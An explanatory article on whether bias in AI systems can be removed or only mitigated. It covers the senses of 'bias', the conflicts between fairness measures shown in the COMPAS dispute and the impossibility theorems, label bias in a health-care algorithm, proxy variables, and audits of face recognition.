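# Whether AI bias can be eliminated or only mitigated, and how small errors grow across a series of decisions

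## What is bias in an AI system, and what would removing it mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who gets a job interview, who gets a loan, which patients enter a care programme and where the police patrol. Most use machine learning, in which a program searches records of past cases for patterns that link facts about people to what later happened to them, then applies those patterns to new people. When such a system errs more often, or more harmfully, against one group than against another, people call it biased. Researchers disagree about whether developers can remove that bias entirely, or can only find it, reduce it and allow for what is left. They disagree partly about the facts and in good part about what "bias" means.

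Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the word "bias" to the Old French *biais*, a slant. It came into English through the game of bowls, where a ball that is heavier on one side rolls along a curve. The ball curves the same way on every throw, and that regularity distinguishes a bias from an ordinary mistake.

### Random error and systematic error

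Bias is a systematic departure from the right value, unlike random error, which scatters around it. If a bathroom scale gives a 70-kilogram person readings of 69, 71, 70.5 and 69.5, the error is random, and averaging shrinks it. When single readings typically miss by an amount σ, the mean of *n* independent readings typically misses by σ/√*n*, so averaging a hundred readings cuts the error to a tenth. If the scale reads 72 every time, it has a bias of 2 kilograms, which averaging doesn't reduce.

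A loan system that turns down good applicants at random does real harm, but spreads it over everyone. If the system is biased against one group, the same people are harmed repeatedly, because the bias is still present at the next decision.

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly builds on this contrast to give a general account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Kelly imagines a basketball referee who confuses two fouls, charging and blocking, and makes wrong calls for both teams in no particular pattern. That referee is incompetent but not biased. A reviewer of *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews responds with a harder case, a referee who calls charging every time, against both teams equally often. The errors are systematic, so Kelly's account makes this referee biased, although intuitively the referee is just bad at the job. Much of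 the difficulty goes away once the norm is specified. The calls lean heavily towards charging when judged against the rule book, but they don't favour either team.

### Three senses of the word

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average value over many samples and the true value. For an estimate θ̂ of a quantity θ,

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where E stands for the average. Nothing here is about blame, and statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimate on purpose, because

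mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance measures random scatter. An unbiased estimate with a variance of 9 has a mean squared error of 9. An estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an error of only 5, so on the whole it lands closer to the truth. The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that developers make this trade deliberately, for instance when they smooth a model so that it does not follow every oddity in a small set of data.

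In machine learning, inductive bias is the set of assumptions a learning method needs in order to go beyond its examples. Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Suppose a lender knows three yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which makes eight possible types, and has records showing whether six of those types repay. Four rules fit the records and differ only on the two missing types. For each missing type, two of the rules predict repayment and two predict default, so without some preference among the rules, the lender has no basis for a prediction. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich and Eun Bae Kong, who made the same point in 1995, that a learner with no bias has to treat every future outcome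 as equally likely. Removing inductive bias would therefore remove the ability to learn. Developers still choose which assumptions to build in, and some choices serve one group worse than another.

In public debate, "bias" usually means unfair treatment. Ghosh and Wilson credit Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems, which in 1996 they defined as systematic and unfair discrimination against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination must meet both conditions to count as bias under this definition. A single glitch is not systematic, and a lender that rejects applicants with no income treats them systematically worse, but most people would not call that unfair. Researchers call the resulting harm allocative when someone loses a job or a loan, and representational when a group is portrayed in a demeaning way.

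Research on AI bias also mixes these senses. Jarrahi and colleagues applied topic modelling, a method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to the abstracts of 6,520 articles on bias in AI. Three of the 18 resulting topics concerned social and ethical bias. Some of the work treated bias as a statistical parameter to tune. Philosophers still argue over whether the word has a neutral sense. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, opposes positing one, and *In Defense of Bias* (2025) is Kelly's reply to Berker and two other critics. Engineers do use the word neutrally, so "all AI is biased" can be a trivial truth or a grave accusation, depending on the conversation.

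### Biased by which norm?

Danks and London define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same system can be biased by one standard and not by another. They imagine a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. The car may have no statistical bias by the standard of Pittsburgh driving, but if its makers intend it for the whole United States, it is biased because it has learned local customs.

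Standards can also conflict. Vox's *Why it’s so damn hard to make AI fair and unbiased* (2022) asks the reader to design an image search engine in a world where 90 percent of chief executives are men. If nine in ten results for "CEO" show men, the search reflects that world but may reinforce a stereotype that helps keep women out of the job. An even split avoids the stereotype but misrepresents the world. Danks and London describe a similar conflict in prediction. A trait such as sex may carry statistical information that law or morality forbids a system to use. Using it violates the legal or moral norm, while leaving it out produces predictions that depart from the statistical norm. They write that the meaning of "unbiased" becomes unclear in such cases, since the word suggests an end-state that nobody can reach.

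A system is biased or unbiased only relative to some norm. Removing a bias means reducing the systematic departure from a named norm to zero, for a stated population and a stated use. Mitigation makes the departure smaller without necessarily eliminating it. Compensation offsets the bias but leaves its source in place. Danks and London suggest that if a sampling process always skews the training data in a known way, developers can build an opposite skew into the algorithm, so that the system as a whole may be statistically unbiased even though neither part is. How well this works depends on how accurately the developers know the direction and size of the original skew.

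### The basic measures

Norms for how to treat groups are usually stated as rates. Suppose a hiring test sorts 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and we could know which of them would do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 50 | 32 |
| Selected, would do well | 40 | 16 |
| Selected, would not (false positives) | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected, would do well (false negatives) | 10 | 16 |
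| Rejected, would not | 40 | 64 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Share of those selected who would do well | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here 50% in A and 32% in B. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom it misses. Which error does harm depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable person a job. When a court uses a system to predict reoffending, it may detain a harmless person because of a false positive.

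A test is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. This test has only two scores, "select" and "reject", and it is calibrated because 80% of those selected and 20% of those rejected would do well in both groups. Yet a capable applicant from group B has a 50% chance of being rejected, compared with 20% for an equally capable applicant from group A.

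The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, compares only selection rates. A procedure has an adverse impact if one group's rate is under 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 20/50, or 40%, far below that threshold. A ratio below 80% does not prove discrimination, but under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule, it raises the question of whether the employer can show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

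In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive portions of those guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The arithmetic remains a useful measure even if its legal standing changes.

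The invented test is unbiased when judged by calibration, but biased when judged by false negative rates or the four-fifths rule. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect test generally cannot satisfy all such measures at once, so anyone who promises to remove its bias has to say which measure in the table they would equalise.

### Ferrara's case for control

In *Eliminating bias in AI may be impossible*, published in The Conversation in 2023, the University of Southern California computer scientist Emilio Ferrara argued that developers should aim to control bias rather than eliminate it. Ferrara, who grew up in Sicily, had asked ChatGPT for a joke about Sicilians and got one implying that they smell. Developers could delete the offending examples from the training data or weaken the association inside the model, but Ferrara argues that even small changes in data or configuration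 can alter a system's behaviour considerably and unpredictably. An engineer who makes the model "unlearn" one bias therefore does not know what else has changed. Other remedies carry similar risks. A model trained to avoid a sensitive subject may give incomplete or misleading answers, and the people who label its data may introduce their own political or cultural leanings.

Ferrara's alternative is to let users set how much bias a system should tolerate. The example is a toxic-language detector that Ferrara built with collaborators. Conventional detectors can wrongly flag posts in African-American English as offensive, but this one takes account of how a group's members talk among themselves. In the article, Ferrara questions whether bias can, or even should, be entirely eliminated. The abstract of *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (Ferrara, 2023) makes a firmer claim, referring to "the inevitable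 persistence of some biases".

At least one well-known correction has gone wrong. Oman Observer's *Can we rid artificial intelligence of bias?* recounts how Google steered its Gemini image generator towards racial diversity, and the tool then produced images of German soldiers of the Second World War who included a Black man and an Asian woman. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had over-applied the adjustment. The case supports Ferrara's warning about side effects, but it less clearly supports the claim that they are impossible to foresee, because wider testing can catch a blanket adjustment that affects requests where it does not belong.

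The boldest part of the argument is that small biases can have a "butterfly effect". Ferrara (2023), in *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, takes the phrase from chaos theory. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny differences in the starting values of a weather model led to drastically different forecasts. In a chaotic system the gap *d* between two almost identical starts grows, at first, roughly as

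*d*(*t*) ≈ *d*(0) · e^(λ*t*), with λ greater than zero,

and researchers can estimate λ, the rate of growth. Ferrara gives no such estimate for AI. The real-world examples are face recognition products with higher error rates for darker-skinned and female faces, a health algorithm that used past costs as a proxy for illness and so scored Black patients below White patients with similar conditions, and a recruiting tool that favoured men after training on ten years of mostly male résumés. Each is a serious disparity with a plausible cause. None follows a small bias through time and compares its size at the start with its size at the end. It is not even clear that the causes were small; ten years of mostly male résumés is hardly the flap of a wing.

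The comparison with chaos also fits badly because small changes in a chaotic system have erratic effects, whereas a bias by definition pushes one way and may grow quite predictably. Ferrara allows that a larger initial bias might have less dramatic consequences, and the paper's reference list includes a 2023 study by K. Jordan whose title describes the variation between training runs as "Harmless and Inevitable". Two of the mechanisms Ferrara lists under the metaphor are more useful than the metaphor itself, and researchers can measure both: feedback loops, in which a system's output becomes its later input, and chains of components whose separate biases compound.

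### The case that bias is correctable

*AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that AI developers can take the same sort of care over their data as survey professionals, who learned to draw random samples and ask neutral questions. It says developers can also test a system by isolating factors such as race, gender and location. Its main example is face recognition, whose weaknesses "can and have been corrected through better data". Software has an advantage over a human manager here, since a tester can run the same application through it twice with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes.

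Even so, ITIF grants that eliminating all bias is "impossible (and often not desirable)", which is close to Ferrara's view. They disagree about how far a given correction goes and whether it damages something else. Those are empirical questions, and the research helps less with them than its volume suggests. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI, published over ten years at four leading venues, and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had made a similar complaint about language-processing research in 2020. Ghosh and Wilson's sample doesn't cover the whole field, since they kept only papers on biases of human identity and, for two of the venues, screened just the first 250 search results. But a reader who wants to know whether a "debiasing" method worked will often find that a score fell,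 without an explanation of what it was supposed to measure.

Ghosh and Wilson use "bias" to mean a slant, much like an opinion, and distinguish it from harm. By their definition, no dataset or output can be free of bias. If bias instead means the gap between 20% and 50% in the hiring table, eliminating it is a goal that engineers can meet or fail to meet.

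## Can a system be fair by every measure at once?

The invented hiring test was fair by one measure and unfair by others. The same is true of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score used in American courts. The dispute over it prompted the modern research on whether a system can satisfy all such measures at once. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which uses a questionnaire to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The questions cover topics such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. Officials consult the score when deciding on bail, sentences and parole.

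### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

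Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and ProPublica's own figures support this. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that, among defendants the tool predicted would reoffend, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants did.

Both sides calculated correctly but divided by different totals. Northpointe started with the people who had high scores and asked how many reoffended, which is what a judge reading the score wants to know. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many had high scores. In its reply to the company, ProPublica stressed how different the tool looks to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals. The two fractions are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate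 as a share of the people flagged, when it is a share of the people who did not have the predicted outcome.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) calculates how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. She imagines a court that gives every high-risk defendant the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of one to three years, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months more on average than their white counterparts. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the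 higher cut-off they preferred.

### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova also showed that the imbalance has a mathematical explanation. The proof links a group's base rate (*p*), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

Take a group of *N* people. Of the *pN* who have the outcome, the system flags *pN*(1 − FNR) correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because PPV is the correct share of all flags. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the rate:

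FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a system is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags have the outcome (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of the people who have the outcome (an FNR of 0.3). In group A the base rate is 50%, so 500 people have the outcome and the system flags 350 of them. Those 350 are 70% of its 500 flags, so it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people without the outcome, a false positive rate (FPR) of 30%. In group B the base rate is 30%. The system flags 210 of the 300 people with the outcome and 90 of the 700 without it, an FPR of 12.9%. A person without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

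In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed while the predictive values were roughly equal for both groups, the error rates had to differ. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

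### What the theorems prove

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: the score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

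Averages are enough to see why. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it. Under the second and third conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *y*/(1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, where the division is undefined and the score is always right.

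The result holds however the scores are produced, including by human judgement. For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's identity allows one further exception, though it seldom helps in practice. If the system never flags anyone wrongly, PPV is 100% and FPR is zero in both groups whatever their base rates, and the groups can also have the same FNR.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests ran into similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. They also extend the result, sorting the usual criteria into three families: equal distributions of scores across groups, equal distributions among people with the same outcome, and equal meaning of a given score. When base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can exactly satisfy more than one of the three.

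The conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates is the simplest to verify. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends checking for it before enforcing equal selection rates. Suppose a system flags 70% of people with the outcome and 30% of people without it, in both groups. If the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, the system flags 50% of group A and 42% of group B. This 8-point gap is the 20-point difference in base rates multiplied by the 40-point difference in flagging rates. Closing the gap while keeping error rates equal would require flagging people with and without the outcome at the same rate, which would make the system useless for telling them apart.

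According to the theorem that gives the paper its title, if two groups' data differ in any way, a system that satisfies every criterion on a fairness checklist, however long, still violates some other criterion. This is true even when base rates are equal. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but its standard is extremely strict, since any statistical difference between the groups counts as a violation, including differences that nobody would think unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola advise designers to choose criteria for the people a system affects.

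### Removing one disparity

None of this means a particular disparity has to stay. Each row of the table equalises a different pair of measures for the two groups from the worked example.

| Measures made equal | PPV (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | FPR (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 12.9% |
| FNR and FPR | 70% / 50% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| PPV and FPR | 70% / 70% | 70% / 30% | 12.9% / 12.9% |

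The second and third rows both eliminate one bias, in which harmless people in group A are wrongly flagged more often than those in group B, but they make the system worse for someone. In the second row, it wrongly flags 120 more people in group B. A developer could produce the third row by cancelling four in seven of group A's flags at random, but the system would then miss 70% of the people in group A who have the outcome. Making fewer mistakes in group A would be a better remedy, though poor data can limit what is achievable even on a single measure.

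The best measure depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most when a screening test leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates when a court decides whom to detain. When a doctor compares a clinical score with a single threshold, calibration matters most.

### How close can a system get?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people who run these systems insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if the groups' rates are allowed to differ by a few percentage points.

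Allowing a small difference between groups on each measure helps, because a system can then spread the disparity over several measures. Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B. If both groups have a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%, their false positive rates are 30% and 20%. If the PPV is instead 72.5% for A and 67.5% for B, and the FNR is 32.5% for A and 27.5% for B, the false positive rates become 25.6% and 23.3%, and no measure differs by more than five points. The same adjustment fails if group B's base rate is 30%, because its false positive rate is then 15.0%, more than ten points below group A's.

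Bell and colleagues searched systematically for such combinations. With a tolerance of five points, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. They also examined 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute, drawn from five real datasets, and only three had no solution. The size of the gap alone did not determine whether a solution existed. A task on travel times had one despite a gap of 20.6 points between racial groups, whose base rates were mostly not far from 50%. There was no solution for a Ukrainian exam outcome that applied to 4.3% of female and 10.7% of male students, a gap of 6.4 points.

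Bell and colleagues show that a selection meeting the constraints can exist, but they leave open how to find a model that would make it. In their tests on real data, an optimiser used everyone's actual outcome to search for a set of people whose selection would meet the constraints. A deployed model doesn't have those outcomes. Their results are also consistent with an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. With a five-point tolerance on the constraints, base rates ten points apart are often close enough to equal.

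Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much disparity there is to spread. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population,

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A | outcome) − P(A | no outcome)].

Miscalibration here is a weighted total of the differences between groups in what a score means, and imbalance is a weighted total of the differences between groups in average score among people with the same outcome. The term in brackets is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% (group A) and 30%, that is 62.5% minus 41.7%, or about 0.21. Halving the squared error halves the total, so better prediction leaves less unfairness of these kinds to distribute. But disparities in opposite directions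 cancel in the sum, so the total can be small even when two disparities are large.

Elzayn and Goldin tried standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one disparity tended to increase another, so reporting a single improved measure can be misleading. Total disparity also grew as accuracy fell.

Developers might also try to get around the theorem by changing the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a test of this by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

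### Does fairness require these measures?

A philosophical reply to the theorems is that most of the conflicting measures were never requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for this with an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin at random, and each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No algorithm could predict better, and the room plays no part in the prediction. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

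| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 of 0.75, 8 of 0.125 | 10 of 0.6, 10 of 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10/20 | 10/20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 | 6/10 |

The base rates are equal, yet the algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria Hedden collected from the literature, satisfying only calibration within groups. Since the algorithm treats nobody unfairly, Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, although violating one may be evidence that something is wrong. Unequal error rates would then be a reason to investigate COMPAS, but would not by themselves make it unfair.

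Hedden concedes that the case is unrealistic, since a room has no history of oppression and does not influence anyone's coin. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, think there is a more basic difference. Someone could establish a coin's label by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it relies on evidence from other people who seem similar. Viganò and colleagues hold that this is in tension with a person's right to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may then require a further condition, such as equal error rates. The coin case does not rule that out. Which condition fairness requires is still a moral question that needs its own argument.

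Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. Calibration's appeal is that a score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. But everyone belongs to many groups. A score that is calibrated for Black and white defendants may still be wrong on average for young women, or for people from one town, and the statistics don't determine which group to use when interpreting one person's score. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because the people an imperfect predictor misjudges can always be treated as a group. That group is artificial, but the same problem arises for ordinary groups. It also affects the other group measures, so Hu's argument weakens the case for calibration without restoring the case for equal error rates.

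Some philosophers propose standards of fairness that don't require equality between groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Lazar and Stone, who consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably burdening the advantaged one. A developer can meet that standard whatever the base rates are.

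### Is fairness "mathematically impossible"?

Hedden quotes scholars who have drawn sweeping conclusions from the theorems, including the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who wrote that "Race neutrality is not attainable". Such claims are correct if "fairness" means exact equality on all the conflicting measures, base rates differ between groups, and predictions of a yes-or-no outcome are imperfect. The claims depend on each of these conditions, but popular versions usually omit them.

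The conflict between fairness measures can disappear when outcomes aren't limited to yes or no. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, the outcome is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, such as the share of a loan that someone repays. The system knows only whether the number is above one half, and predicts 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if it isn't. One group makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, so the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The predictions are far from perfect, yet a given prediction means the same in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction whichever group they belong to. The example depends on group membership being related to the outcome only through whether it is above one half, which will be rare in practice.

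Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, object that people who call fairness impossible because statistical measures conflict are "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and doubts that an algorithm's statistical properties are the right subject at all.

The theorems also take the recorded base rates as given. COMPAS researchers counted arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. If policing accounts for part of the gap between 51% and 39%, then part of the conflict between fairness measures comes from the records. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to those records and still overstate one group's risk of offending.

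## Would better data or better models remove the bias?

How much better data would help depends on where a bias comes from. If arrest records overstate one group's offending, for example, the obvious remedy is more accurate records. Kush Varshney of IBM told IEEE Spectrum that eliminating bias fully is almost impossible, partly because it can enter at so many stages. Developers can often correct a badly chosen target or a shortage of examples, but they can do far less about outcomes that can't be predicted from the available facts, or about errors in the records that nobody can detect.

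### Predicting the wrong thing

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a system learns to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers seldom get. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

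At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The company had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, since sicker patients usually cost more. Its cost predictions were close to unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. By predicting cost accurately, the algorithm therefore underestimated how sick Black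 patients were relative to white patients. A larger dataset or a more powerful model would only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
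|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

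The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. In a joint experiment, a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a cut of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and the result is strong evidence that a large bias can have a simple remedy. However, this was only an experiment, not a product in use, and it did not remove all of the excess. Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of illness, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

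### Deleting race or sex from the inputs

The care algorithm's makers deliberately excluded race, but the label still introduced bias. Leaving out a sensitive trait can also fail because other inputs act as proxies for it.

Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 60% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally creditworthy applicants from group B, and the bank trains a model on those decisions. The groups are the same size and live in two districts, one 90% A and the other 90% B. A model given only the applicant's district will predict approval rates of 58% and 42% for the two districts. The average prediction is then 56.4% for group A and 43.6% for group B. The model has no record of anyone's group, yet it reproduces 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap. Adding more inputs that differ between the groups, such as schools or first names, would bring the gap closer to 20 points.

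A proxy can be hard to recognise. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None is relevant to predicting stroke, but all three are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The model may therefore work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

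Disparities can persist without an obvious proxy. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) left sex out of a model that used census data to predict who earned over $50,000. The model wrongly predicted earnings above $50,000 for 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women who earned less than that.

Deleting the trait can even make matters worse. If a symptom signals different risks in men and women, a model that doesn't know a patient's sex must use one compromise estimate for both. Without group data, nobody can measure the disparity between groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found a racial disparity because the hospital had recorded patients' race.

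Sometimes removing race is the right correction, though. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, doctors too often failed to diagnose lung disease in Black patients, partly because lung tests took race into account. In 2023, an expert panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided that doctors should not consider race when interpreting the tests.

### Too few examples

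A model learns little about a group that rarely appears in its training data. Face analysis, ITIF's main example of correctable bias, shows how much adding examples can help. In early 2018, MIT researchers tested commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018) reports that Microsoft's system misclassified 20.8% of women with darker skin.

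Microsoft expanded its training data and began collecting more varied faces. Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones* reports that the company cut error rates for people with darker skin by a factor of up to 20. Microsoft also improved the classifier, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at IBM, Microsoft and Face++, the three companies in the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for this group.

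A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), used different photographs. On the male-or-female task, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. It was 19.10 points for Clarifai, a company that neither of the earlier audits had tested. But on age classification, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and darker-skinned women again fared worst. The two companies had nearly closed the gap that auditors had publicised, but still had a large one on a closely related task. These measurements date from January 2020, and the gaps in today's products may be different.

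Training a model on more data from the group it serves poorly doesn't always remove the bias. *Why eliminating A.I. bias is harder than it seems* (Kahn, 2022) describes a system that analyses brain scans. A version trained only on scans of Black Americans still performed worse on Black patients than the standard version did on white patients. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suspected that earlier researchers had used mostly white patients to map the regions of the brain and calibrate the scanners. If so, the bias was already present in the measurements.

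### Finding the source of a gap

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tell which remedy a gap needs. They divide each group's error rate into three parts and compare the groups on each:

gap = |(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|.

N is noise, the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available inputs. B is bias in the statistical sense, which arises when a model is too simple to fit the pattern. V is variance, the error that comes from learning from one limited sample rather than another.

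| Main source of the gap | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Noise | Measure something new about people |
| Statistical bias | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | Collect more examples, especially from the smaller group |

In the income model, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. A developer needs different information to reduce those gaps. Among executives and managers, for example, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men, perhaps because the job categories were too coarse to explain women's pay. A model that predicted book ratings also had a larger error for female authors than for male ones, but the researchers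 estimated that more reviews of books by women might eliminate the difference.

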